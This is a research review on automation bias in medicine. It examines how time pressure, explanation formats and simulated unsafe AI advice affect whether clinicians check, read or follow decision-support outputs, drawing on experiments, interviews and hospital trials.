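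*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. So an explanation that leaves the output just as hard to verify could increase people's trust without helping them catch errors.

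In *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, Du, Liu and Xian (2026) asked 214 university teachers to mark the same Chinese essay on online education. Each teacher also received a report from an invented AI detector, which put the essay's AI-generated share at 7% or 87%. For half the teachers, the report also highlighted four sentences in red as needing review. The researchers had written these sentences to sound conventional, with no obvious errors of fact or logic, so the highlighting looked like evidence but gave teachers no way to find out who had written the essay.

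Teachers who saw the 87% figure gave the essay lower marks. The highlighting changed the size of this effect for several measures, including the percentage mark, originality and logical structure, but not clearly for the overall rating out of ten. Du and colleagues interpret this as the highlighting selectively amplifying suspicion. Some of the drop may be reasonable, since suspecting that a student used AI is grounds to doubt the essay's originality, but its logical structure is the same whoever wrote it. The experiment used one essay and compared two extreme figures. Only 7.5% of the teachers had used such a detector before, so teachers who know how often detectors are wrong might react less.

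Opening an explanation also doesn't prevent automation bias by itself, because the explanation usually comes from the same system as the output. If the doctor presses "why?", reads that a fast breathing rate raised the score, and feels that she has checked it without looking at the patient or the chart, the system has still replaced her own search. The operators in Berlin could do better because the tank levels were evidence about the fault that didn't depend on the software's diagnosis. An explanation helps users check an output when it directs them to independent evidence, for example by prompting the doctor to count her patient's breaths again.

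### When skipping the check makes sense

Anyone who relies on an imperfect system will do worse when it is wrong, even if they rely on it as much as they should. Suppose a radiologist would get 80 of 100 cases right on her own, an AI gets 95 right, and she cannot tell which of its outputs are wrong. By always following the AI, she would get 15 more cases right than she would alone. But a researcher who looked only at the AI's 5 errors would find that she had followed all 5 and might diagnose severe automation bias.

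If she could check the outputs, the balance of expected gain and effort described earlier would determine whether she should. The Berlin experiments measured checking without accounting for effort. Under their measure, looking at every relevant reading is perfect, and anything less is some degree of complacency. But an operator who looks at 60% of the readings may be careless, or may have judged correctly that the rest are not worth the time. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that errors that seem to come from complacency may often come from the complex ways people make decisions under uncertainty. They also argue that how people use a computer's help depends on the case, their skills and the computer's design.

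The mammography experiment gave radiologists some reason to trust the AI. The AI's first ten suggestions all looked right, so a radiologist who began with no idea how accurate it was could reasonably have estimated that the next would be right about 92% of the time. (Laplace's rule of succession adds one to the successes and two to the attempts, which gives 11/12.) But 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and an AI with that error rate throughout would have got the first ten right only about 3% of the time. The experiment may therefore have partly measured a sensible response to misleading evidence, although the radiologists also had 40 further images that could have changed their minds.

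Some of the behaviour in the 2012 study looks like an attempt to save effort. People dropped the least useful readings first and kept almost all the essential ones, and the essential steps they did skip were the ones that took the most work. The maze experiments are consistent with this, since a larger bonus reduced over-reliance.

Saving effort is a less convincing explanation for the 11 people who opened every necessary reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. They had already clicked, and the answer was on the screen. They may have been saving attention instead, by not thinking about the results of a check that had always come out the same way. But a check without attention takes time and catches no errors, so they would have saved more by not clicking at all.

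Many studies lack the comparisons needed to distinguish automation bias from an efficient use of effort. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with trainee doctors in breast imaging, counted an answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. Finding out how many trainees would have made the same mistake anyway requires a group that judges the same cases without advice, like the unaided operators in the 2012 study.

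Researchers could tell participants how often the system is wrong, then vary that rate, the harm an error causes and the effort of checking. People who skip checks only when they aren't worth the effort should check more when errors are more common or more serious. If someone's checking hardly changes, their decision to skip checks is harder to defend. Asking people to estimate the error rate would show who skips checks because they underestimate it. Better information could help those people, but it is unlikely to help someone who knows the true rate and still doesn't check when it would be worth the effort.

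None of this would show that automation is the cause unless some participants received the same advice, with the same record of success, from a human colleague. If they checked the colleague just as little, the cause would be how people treat reliable advice in general. A study by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, described by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, already gives some reason for doubt, because it found no general tendency to follow an algorithm. Its participants were more likely to follow a negative rating when it concerned someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, so they seem to have accepted the output because it matched what they already believed.

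## What does time pressure change?

Suppose the emergency department fills up and the doctor has three minutes for each patient instead of ten. She may stop pressing "why?", or she may press it but read only the first line, so she sees "breathing rate" and doesn't think about when the nurse measured it. Or she may give the score of 8 more weight, whether or not she opens the explanation.

A deadline can affect whether people open an explanation, how they read it, or how much weight they give the AI, and any of these can change without the others. For example, a doctor who never opens explanations on quiet days can still rely more on the AI's score when she is rushed. Most experiments with deadlines record only people's answers, so they measure how much weight people give the AI but not whether they open or read explanations.

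### Opening and reading against the clock

The most direct test would put an explanation behind a button, limit people's time and count the clicks. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues came close in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), but they always displayed the explanation with the recommendation, and suggested that future research study on-demand help.

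The closest evidence on seeking information comes from literature searches. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* (van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues, 2020), 109 people, most of them final-year medical students, answered 16 clinical questions from memory, then again with a search engine for medical papers and a limit of three, six or nine minutes per question. Searching raised their share of right answers from 36.1% to 64.7% when they felt they had plenty of time, but only from 30.7% to 41.0% when they felt they had too little. They also changed right answers to wrong ones more often when they felt short of time.

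So a hurried search can mislead people as well as fail to help them. But van der Vegt and colleagues grouped the answers by how rushed people said they had felt, and a question with no easy answer in the literature would make anyone feel rushed, so some of the gap may come from the difficulty of the questions. The participants were also told to search, so the experiment measures how searching affects people's answers and is weak evidence of whether they would have searched on their own.

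Time pressure can also make people examine the evidence itself less. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, describe an earlier study in which people with an automated aid searched medical X-rays less when they had less time.

Some time limits are too short for people to read an explanation. Two clinicians who thought aloud for *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* spent an average of 17 seconds on a feature-importance chart and more than 30 on the slowest of the three formats, though talking probably slowed them down. In *Timing Matters* (Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues), 17 players of a simple game took an average of 2.58 seconds to act on a brief cue telling them which colour of coin to collect. A ten-second countdown leaves time for a cue like that, but probably not for a ranking of factors. But in the drop-out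 study by Spillner and colleagues, people spent less than five seconds on nearly half of the explanations even without a deadline, so in some settings a deadline may do little to reduce reading.

### Explained and unexplained advice under a deadline

If hurried people don't take in explanations, advice should influence them about equally whether or not it comes with an explanation. Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, found this pattern, although their experiment is weak evidence that hurry caused it. They gave 32 physicians in Vienna four hours to assess the records of 59 critically ill patients. For each patient, the physician estimated the chance of survival with intensive care, saw an estimate supposedly calculated by an AI, and then estimated again. About half the AI estimates came with a chart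 of the most influential factors.

The median weight of advice was 0.31 with the chart and 0.35 without it, a difference that chance could explain. In 30% of cases the physicians didn't change their estimates. Laxar and colleagues suggest that time stress left the physicians little opportunity to question the advice. But the physicians finished in a median of 179 minutes, an hour before the limit, and the study had no comparison group without a time limit.

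The chart is a bigger problem because it mixed real factors with fictional ones, and the researchers had generated its values at random. Physicians who studied it closely had good reason to trust the advice less, and some did question its contents. If others found the chart reassuring without studying it, the two reactions could have cancelled out. Months later, the researchers asked the physicians how much they had trusted each system. Those who remembered gave a median rating of 7 out of 10 to the system with the chart and 4 to the one without it.

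Greinecker's (2025) master's thesis, *Investigating the Temporal Aspects of AI Explanations*, compared decisions made with and without a time limit. In the study, 239 online participants looked for the cartoon character Waldo in crowded pictures while an AI suggested whether he was there. The time limit made people less accurate and more likely to go along with the AI. Some participants also saw a mock-up of a visual explanation, which made them faster and more likely to go along with the AI, but no more accurate.

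The extra compliance came mainly when the AI correctly said Waldo was there and when it wrongly said he wasn't. Greinecker worries about the second case, because its medical equivalent is a doctor who accepts an AI's wrong judgment that a scan shows no tumour. If visual explanations save time by giving people a reason to stop searching, a deadline could make them especially tempting.

When an explanation appears is separate from how long people have to read it. *When to Explain?*, a study of 303 people, found that explanations shown before the output seemed most valuable when the AI was biased, while those shown after it did better when the AI was unbiased. Showing both tended to make people feel that their trust was better calibrated, but a rushed user would have twice as much to read.

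### How much weight people give the AI

The face-matching study by Hua and colleagues offered no explanations, so it isolates the AI's influence. They recruited 129 people in the United States through an online platform to judge whether 78 pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each pair disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds, and every participant judged 26 pairs at each limit. Participants answered, saw a simulated face-recognition system's verdict ("same" or "different"), and then answered again with no time limit but without seeing the faces again. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

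| Time to view the faces | Right before the verdict | Right after the verdict | Changed their answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

People changed their answers most often under the tightest limit, two seconds, and their accuracy rose most there, by 14.8 percentage points against 12.2 with ten seconds. Time pressure also made their first answers worse, so they had more to correct, and the extra changes need not mean that they trusted the system more. Dividing the share of answers changed by the share of first answers that were wrong (derived from the averages in the paper) gives 0.48 at two seconds and 0.46 at ten. By that rough measure, people were about equally willing to change their minds under both limits.

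People also did not endorse significantly more of the system's errors under the tightest limit. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell after its verdict by 44% of its initial level with a two-second limit, 45% with five seconds and 31% with ten. These results leaned in the direction the researchers had predicted, but they warn that the system made only two errors at each limit, too few for a firm conclusion. An earlier version with an easier set of faces also showed the expected pattern, but the effects were not statistically significant.

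Pathologists under time pressure also relied more on AI without making errors more often. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate beside each image. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown. Reliance on the AI averaged 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it.

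That reliance measure divides the distance between an expert's two estimates by that distance plus the distance from the second estimate to the AI's figure. Unlike the weight of advice, it ignores whether the expert moved towards the AI or away from it. Suppose an expert first says 40%, the AI says 60%, and two weeks later the expert says 30%. The weight of advice is −0.5, but the reliance measure is 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25. Any inconsistency between the two rounds therefore counts as reliance, and a countdown is likely to make estimates less consistent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same experiment further, using a statistical model that keeps track of direction. In that analysis, the AI's figure again had more influence under the countdown, though slightly less than the experts' own first estimates. Noisy first estimates could exaggerate this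 result too, because they would predict the final ones less well.

The researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, the share that one kind of DNA test requires. In 38 of 560 estimates, the expert moved from the correct side to the wrong side with the AI, 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without. The countdown seemed to make these errors larger (27.8 percentage points from the truth on average, against 19.4), but the errors varied so much in size that, with only 19 in each group, the difference could be due to chance. In another 29 cases, the expert moved from the wrong side to the correct one with the AI. The AI therefore led to more new errors than corrections at the 25% threshold, although it brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average.

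Swaroop and colleagues found the clearest rise in over-reliance. Their participants solved puzzles in which they used a set of rules to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an inferior but acceptable one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. If an acceptable medicine counts as half right, the AI scored 70%. Its explanation named an intermediate symptom that led to the recommendation, a link people could check against the rules. In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some had no timers, while others had one timer for the whole session and another recommending 60 seconds per puzzle.

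| Help from the AI | Score, without and with timers | Seconds per puzzle | Followed inferior or wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66% and 51% | 86 and 44 | – |
| Advice and explanation from the start | 77% and 74% | 76 and 41 | 41% and 59% |
| Advice and explanation after a first answer | 79% and 76% | 79 and 55 | 36% and 44% |

People who had the advice from the start followed far more of its errors when they were timed, even though the screen showed a reason they could check. They may have stopped checking the reason, or checked it and skipped the longer search for a better medicine. Their average score hardly fell, but they also got through more puzzles, so they followed more faulty advice in total. At 41 seconds per puzzle, a 20-minute session holds about 29 puzzles. About 12 of those have faulty advice, and people would follow it in 7. At 76 seconds per puzzle, the session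 holds 16, and people would follow faulty advice in 2 to 3 of them.

Other research has found that time pressure can reduce reliance, perhaps because a deadline can shorten different parts of a decision. Cao, Gómez Caballero and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the time for each part separately, using tasks in which people answered before seeing the AI's advice. According to Swaroop and colleagues' summary, less time to examine the case did not consistently increase reliance, but less time to reconsider after seeing the advice usually reduced it. This may be because keeping their own answer was the quickest option, whereas accepting the advice is quickest when it is shown from the start.

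### More errors accepted, more decisions right

It may seem contradictory that hurried people can follow more of an AI's errors and still benefit more from its help. Suppose the emergency doctor has 100 patients to admit or send home, and the AI is right about 85 of them. With enough time she would be right about 80 on her own, but in a hurry only about 60. If her errors and the AI's are unrelated, the hurried decisions divide up like this:

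| | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hurried doctor right | 51 | 9 |
| Hurried doctor wrong | 34 | 6 |

They disagree about 43 patients. Suppose she can't tell which of these disagreements the AI has got right, and sides with it in 40% of them, or in 80%:

siding with the AI in 40%: 51 + 0.4 × 34 + 0.6 × 9 = 70 right decisions

siding with the AI in 80%: 51 + 0.8 × 34 + 0.2 × 9 = 80 right decisions

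Heavier reliance gives her ten more right decisions, but she catches about 2 of the AI's 15 errors instead of 5. Looking only at the AI's errors would hide the gain, as in the earlier radiologist example.

The result depends on the AI being more accurate than the hurried doctor. *The PERFORM Study* suggests that time pressure can widen the gap in accuracy. Residents in obstetrics and gynaecology answered 73.2% of questions correctly with no time limit and 49.6% with one, or 56.5% after an adjustment for harder questions. Language models scored 76.9% without the limit and 67.5% with it. The residents had no AI help, so the study shows only how much they might have gained from it.

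An average can also hide the AI's poor performance on some patients. Suppose it is right about only half of those who have just walked in from the car park. Siding with it in 80% of disagreements instead of 40% would then lower the hurried doctor's accuracy for these patients from 56% to 52%. Some errors also do more harm than others. In the main example, relying more on the AI corrects 13.6 of the doctor's mistakes but lets through 3.6 more of the AI's. The benefit would disappear if each of the AI's errors did about four times as much harm as one of hers.

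She would do even better by always following the AI, which would give her 85 right decisions. Under every time limit, Hua and colleagues' participants averaged 80% or less with a system that was right 92.3% of the time, so they too would have done better by always following it. To beat 85, the doctor has to tell the AI's good outputs from its bad ones, which an explanation might help her do. If explanations exposed a third of the AI's errors and never misled her, she would reach 90. Reading 100 of them at 17 seconds each would take 28 minutes, the time she has for nine patients. A deadline therefore counts against reading in the rule for checking, because time spent on explanations is taken from other patients.

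### A countdown and a busy shift

These experiments mostly test short, visible time limits on single decisions. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists' deadlines come from the number of specimens they must examine, and that people might react differently to a countdown. Hua and colleagues cite a target of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger at passport control. They also cite face-matching research in which one limit for a whole set of decisions did more harm than a limit on each decision. With one overall limit, a person can take longer over a doubtful case but has to make up the time on later ones.

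The Vienna experiment is the closest to a real workload, with 59 patients in one sitting, but it lasted an afternoon at most. Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment offers a hint about longer exposure. It alternated five-minute shifts with and without timers, and people who had worked against the clock kept up their faster pace after the timers were removed. If doctors do the same, those who stop opening explanations during a busy week may not start again when their workload eases.

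Sustained workload may even push people away from a system's advice. Clinicians in *A survey of factors affecting clinician acceptance of clinical decision support* said that they were often behind schedule, and that when they were, they were much less likely to accept the suggestions in computer alerts. The survey is older, relies on self-reports and concerned a different kind of advice. Accepting a reminder about an overdue screening test creates another task, whereas accepting the AI's answer in a laboratory study finishes the task. Opening an explanation also adds work, so a long, busy shift might well make doctors open fewer explanations while relying more on the scores. Physicians in the studies reviewed by *Health Care Professionals' Experience of Using AI* said they lacked time to use AI tools fully.

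Interruptions during a decision are a separate problem, which none of these experiments tested. Even if a doctor has enough time to read an explanation, a nurse may call her away after she opens it, and she may come back remembering the 8 but not the breathing rate.

Hospitals with a "why?" button could study the effect of workload outside a laboratory by comparing how often the same doctor opens explanations when many patients are waiting and when few are. The comparison would need to adjust for how sick the patients were, since a doctor may skip the explanation for an obvious emergency even when she has time to read it.

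## How do clinicians use explanations?

Physicians may pay little attention to explanations even when they are not in a hurry. Researchers at Imperial College London used the simulated intensive care ward mentioned earlier to test how doctors respond to dangerous AI advice and whether they turn to the AI's explanations for help. They published the experiment in two papers. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) covers the decisions of all 38 physicians. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) covers where 19 of them looked, because the researchers could not get usable eye-tracking data from the other 19.

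### Dangerous advice on a simulated ward

Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient was a mannequin with a monitor and a paper chart, and a researcher played the nurse. After examining the patient, the physician chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed the doses the AI recommended, along with four explanations:

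- the three past cases that had most influenced the AI
- the five inputs that mattered most
- the predicted effect of the new doses on the patient's risk of dying
- a sentence on how much better the AI rated its recommendation than the alternatives

The physician could then change the doses. Finally, the researchers asked whether the physician would stop the AI if it were about to give its doses automatically.

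The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI, and each physician received four safe ones and two unsafe ones. The unsafe ones were extreme, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The decisions below come from all 38 physicians, and the fixations from the 19 with eye-tracking data.

| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
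| --- | --- | --- |
| Would stop the AI | 29% | 83% |
| Wanted a senior or second opinion after seeing the advice | 36% | 57% |
| Average fixations on the AI's screen | 704 | 962 |
| Average fixations on the explanations | 75 | 94 |

Some physicians who would have let an unsafe recommendation through had asked for a senior colleague's help, and the colleague would probably have caught it. Counting these cases as caught raises the share caught from 83% to 92%, leaving about 6 of the 76 unsafe recommendations uncaught.

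The physicians looked at the AI's screen much more when the advice was unsafe, but the increase for the explanations was small enough to be due to chance. They didn't clearly look more at the chart or the monitor either. Most of them seem to have recognised the danger from the doses alone, because they had just chosen their own and could see at once that the AI's were very different. They had little reason to read the explanations, like the users in Dhaliwal's experiment who hardly agreed with the system.

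The gaze data are weak evidence that physicians ignored the explanations, though. Fixations on the explanations rose by a quarter, compared with 37% for the whole screen, so the explanations kept roughly the same share of attention. The comparison covers 38 unsafe cases, two for each of 19 physicians, and Nagendran and colleagues calculated afterwards that they had too few participants to detect a difference of this size. The 19 were also less experienced than the full group. About a third had worked in intensive care for at least five years, compared with 55% of all participants.

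Another problem is that each patient's explanations were identical whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe, so a physician who studied them closely would have found little to help distinguish safe advice from unsafe. The experiment can therefore show whether alarming advice makes physicians look at explanations, but it is a poor test of whether a good explanation would help them.

Physicians asked for a senior or second opinion more often after seeing unsafe advice (57% of cases) than before seeing any recommendation (40%). Those with less than five years' experience asked far more often than the others (70% against 28%). Asking was easy in the study, because they only had to answer a question from the researchers. On a real ward, a junior doctor might have to wake a consultant at night, and might try the explanation first.

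The physicians mostly kept to their first impressions when the nurse challenged them. Each physician saw two unsafe cases, and in one of them the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind about stopping the AI. Only two physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe recommendation to accepting it.

Time pressure can't explain any of these results, because the physicians had no deadline and took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient. The simulation also left out most of the interruptions and competing tasks of a real intensive care unit, where physicians would probably have less time to read explanations.

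Afterwards, the physicians rated the usefulness of the explanations at 3.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4. They rated the past cases at only 1.4, although these had attracted the most gaze for their size on the screen. Ratings did not correlate with gaze for any of the four explanations, perhaps because people also look for a long time at things they can't make sense of.

### Do explanations change what doctors prescribe?

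In an earlier experiment, the same group tested whether an explanation gives advice more influence (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*). They asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe the same two drugs for patients described on a computer. Each doctor saw 16 patients from a set of 24. For some patients, the doctor saw only the clinical details. For others, the screen also showed the doses other doctors had chosen, the doses an AI recommended, or the AI's doses with a feature-importance explanation. This time the AI was real, and the group had trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients.

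| What the doctor saw | Average change in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Time per patient (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical details only | – | 83 |
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 83 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 79 |
| AI's doses and explanation | 85 | 83 |

The changes are relative to what doctors prescribed for the same patients without any advice. The AI's recommendation clearly influenced the doctors, but the explanation did not increase that influence. Results for the vasopressor were similar, with an average change of 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both AI conditions.

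Doctors took about four seconds longer per patient when they were shown an explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. Few of them probably spent long on it, unless they saved time elsewhere. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that doctors facing one tiring decision after another may quickly have formed a habit of using the explanation or ignoring it. Some doctors certainly read it, because they commented that the factors it listed made no physiological sense.

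The average could also hide opposite reactions. A good explanation should make doctors follow good advice more and bad advice less, and these changes might cancel out. Experts don't agree on the right doses for sepsis, so the experiment could measure how much the AI changed doctors' decisions but not whether it improved them.

Researchers can check this more easily when the correct diagnosis is known. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) studied clinicians who received explanations from a biased model. Festor and colleagues summarise research on this question as finding that explanations did not help physicians identify biased models. Bias is hard to spot from an explanation for a single patient. Suppose a model relies too much on age when it diagnoses pneumonia. A doctor would have to notice that age ranks high in the explanation, judge that it ranks too high even though it might seem a good reason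 in any one case, and remember this when the next elderly patient arrives.

All this research predates current AI systems. Feature importance also explains fairly little, and a fluent written rationale might influence doctors more, whether or not the advice is right.

### Which format do clinicians read?

Clinicians who skip one kind of explanation may read another. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* compared three kinds of explanation among ten specialists at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, five in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine. Each specialist judged ten real COVID-19 patients for whom software had predicted either admission to hospital or care at home. The three kinds were a feature-importance chart, a decision tree that led to the prediction through yes-or-no checks, and a Bayesian network, which shows how factors affect one another's probabilities.

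The infectious disease specialists preferred the feature-importance chart in 72% of cases. The emergency doctors were more divided, preferring the chart in 44% and the tree in 36%. One emergency doctor said the tree resembled the flowcharts he already had in his head. The two clinicians who thought aloud often skipped the Bayesian network because they found it hard to understand. All three explanations were visible without a click, so the clinicians only had to choose which to read, and that choice depended on the format.

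The clinicians agreed with the prediction in 86 of 100 judgments, although the researchers had chosen cases so that half the predictions were wrong. Even if the clinicians agreed with every correct prediction, they must also have agreed with at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones (72%). The two who thought aloud each agreed with nine of ten predictions. They spent a reasonable amount of time on the wrong ones, but this rarely led them to disagree.

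This looks like severe over-reliance, but it's unclear from the study how much of it came from the AI or the explanations. The clinicians didn't give an answer before seeing the prediction, and no group worked without one. The wrong predictions always came last and seem to have involved harder patients. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and another doctor might reasonably have decided differently. The more experienced clinicians tended to agree with the AI more, whereas in the mammography experiment experience gave some protection against wrong advice. The Pavia study had only ten clinicians, so its trend could easily be due to chance in who took part.

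### What clinicians say explanations are for

Interviews can reveal uses that these experiments didn't test. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a prototype that warns when a patient is likely to get worse. *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* (Cooper, Haroon and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 British professionals, including 13 qualified or trainee GPs, about how an AI tool might help choose an antidepressant for "Janet", an invented patient with several long-term illnesses. *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* (Seelam, Yang and colleagues, 2026) draws on work with eight perfusionists, the specialists who run the heart-lung machine during heart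 surgery.

Most of these people were predicting how they would behave. None of the Australian clinicians described using AI-based decision support at work, and 18 of the 20 British professionals had little or no experience of AI in health care. The perfusionists tried a prototype, but experts had written its recommendations by hand.

**Checking whether an output is plausible.** Twelve of the 14 Australian clinicians said an explanation should prompt them to review the patient, and that they should weigh it with everything else they knew. Seven wanted explanations that fitted their own way of thinking. Rahman and colleagues also showed them how two explanation methods can disagree. For one patient, the warning was correct, but only one method listed the vital sign that later set off the hospital's alarm. Such differences mostly didn't trouble the clinicians as long as the warning was accurate.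 One nurse said she would take the warning seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because finding out what was wrong with the patient was her job.

That is a sensible way to treat a warning meant to bring someone to the bedside. But every warning in the exercise was correct, so the exercise did not test whether clinicians could recognise a false one from its explanation. Clinicians also can't reliably judge an explanation by whether it fits their own thinking, because they and the AI may be making the same mistake, as with the emergency patient's breathing rate.

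The Imperial simulation gives little sign that explanations prompt physicians to recheck the patient's data. Physicians shown an alarming recommendation and a screen full of explanations did not clearly look more at the chart or the monitor, but they had examined the patient only minutes earlier. A doctor warned about a patient she hasn't seen since the morning has more reason to check.

**Resolving a disagreement.** Rahman and colleagues concluded that senior clinicians would want an explanation mainly when the AI's output differed from what they expected. The British professionals expressed similar views. Nine of the 20 said they would have more confidence in a recommendation if they could see the reasons for it, especially if it was unfamiliar. Eleven would be comfortable trusting one that matched their usual practice. One GP said he wouldn't double-check the tool, because that would defeat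 the point of having it.

An older experiment lets us compare such statements with behaviour. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) asked 23 health professionals to admit or discharge ten invented cancer patients with COVID-19. A tool recommended what to do. For the first five patients it gave only a score, and for the other five it added a feature-importance chart and a plot comparing the patient with earlier patients.

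| | Median time when they agreed with the tool | Median time when they disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score only | 48 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Score and explanation | 38 seconds | 84 seconds |

Participants took 46 seconds longer to disagree with the AI than to agree with it when an explanation was on the screen, and 13 seconds longer when there was none. This is consistent with people reading explanations when they disagreed and skipping them when they agreed, as many said in interviews they would. But the study recorded only total time, not time spent reading explanations. The explanations always came in the second half, when participants had become faster at the task or lost interest in it, and the increase from 61 to 84 seconds when they disagreed could be due to chance. Nine of the 23 participants spent less than six minutes in total on the ten patients.

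The tool wrongly recommended sending two patients home. Both needed admission because of complications or risks from recent chemotherapy, but the tool assessed only the severity of COVID-19. Fifteen of the 23 professionals followed the wrong advice that came without an explanation, and 11 followed the wrong advice that came with one. Since these were different patients, the drop is not good evidence that the explanation helped. A ranking of factors shows only what the model took into account, so to find the error, a reader had to notice that the danger from chemotherapy was missing.

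Before they saw explanations, 20 of the 23 participants wanted to know which features had contributed to a recommendation. Once they had this information, their ratings of trust, satisfaction and understanding didn't change significantly. Twelve found the tool more helpful with the explanation when they were unsure what to do, but five found it less helpful. Wysocki and colleagues suggest that an explanation can raise new doubts when its reasons differ from the clinician's own, even if the clinician agrees with the recommendation.

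Sixteen of the 20 British professionals thought a decision tool could be educational, particularly when it suggested something they hadn't expected. In the Australian study, clinicians said that junior staff would need explanations more than senior staff, who could rely on their own experience. The perfusionists also saw a use for explanations after surgery, when the team could review and discuss a recommendation. A debriefing avoids the limits on attention during an operation, but the explanation can then only improve later decisions.

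The behavioural evidence on juniors is indirect. In the cancer study, people with less expertise found the tool more helpful even without an explanation, so they valued at least some of the advice for itself. On the simulated ward, juniors wanted to ask a senior colleague far more often than other physicians did. A senior colleague, unlike a list of factors, can answer follow-up questions and find out what the junior has misunderstood. None of these studies measured learning. Researchers could measure it by letting junior doctors practise with or without explanations and then testing both groups on new patients without the AI.

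Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less as users become familiar with it. This is a prediction, because they interviewed each person only once, about a prototype. It is plausible, since students using Bahel and colleagues' tutoring software looked at explanations for less time after the first few. Little is lost if clinicians stop reading explanations because they know the tool's limits rather than because they have become complacent.

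**Justifying a decision to a patient.** One GP wanted a tool that could explain the trade-offs in Janet's treatment so that he could discuss them with her. Taking the antidepressant sertraline with her aspirin might make her bleed, while another drug might lead to weight gain or raise her blood pressure. Another participant worried that so much information would overwhelm patients. Two professionals thought an explanation could also help them document why they had chosen a treatment, while three were concerned about their legal position if they didn't follow the AI.

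An explanation meant to help a clinician talk with a patient would differ from most of those in the experiments. A feature ranking might show that a patient's age and kidney function influenced the recommendation, but she would want to know why this drug is better for her than the other one. The experiments also measured only the clinician's decision. A GP might choose the same drug with or without the explanation and still use the explanation to describe the choice more clearly to the patient, so the finding that explanations barely changed prescriptions doesn't count against this use. None of these studies observed a clinician explaining an AI's recommendation to a real patient, so the value of explanations in those conversations is still a matter of opinion.

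Seven of the 14 Australian participants wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional. The perfusionists expected resistance to anything that required a response during surgery, and one of the GPs said that a tool requiring constant clicks wouldn't be used. A clinician who doesn't open the explanation for a routine patient may therefore be using it as these participants intended. A low opening rate would be more worrying if it were just as low for complex patients and surprising outputs, the cases in which participants said they would want an explanation.

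Seelam and colleagues watched five perfusionists use a working prototype that included decision-tree explanations. Requesting an explanation was one of 15 tasks the researchers set, and participants completed 84% of the tasks without help. This suggests that perfusionists could probably find an explanation if they wanted one, but in this study they requested it because the researchers told them to.

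### Evidence from working hospitals

None of these experiments and interviews recorded how often clinicians open explanations during ordinary shifts. In *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, Hildt (2025) describes empirical data on explainability in medicine as scarce. Hospital logs could help fill the gap, but only if they distinguish opening an explanation from seeing a score. The display counts for the COVID-19 score mentioned earlier do not make this distinction.

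Results from simulations may also not hold in real wards. Festor and colleagues mention an alert for acute kidney injury that had performed well on past records but worsened patients' outcomes when a hospital used it.

A trial in Copenhagen shows how hard it can be to tell what role explanations play in practice. As Hildt describes it, an AI system analysed emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher, without an explanation, when it detected a likely cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it had detected more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, and detected them sooner. But in the randomised trial, which used live calls, dispatchers who received the alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than those who did not. They seem to have given the alerts little weight.

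Some researchers have proposed that explanations would have made the dispatchers more willing to act on the alerts. That is possible, since the dispatchers had no way to judge whether an alert was right. But nobody studied why they disregarded the alerts, and Hildt points to other plausible causes, including poor training and the tool's fairly high number of false alarms. A dispatcher who has learned that many alerts are false may ignore the next one even if it comes with an explanation. She is also listening to a frightened caller, and time spent reading an explanation delays the instructions for resuscitation.

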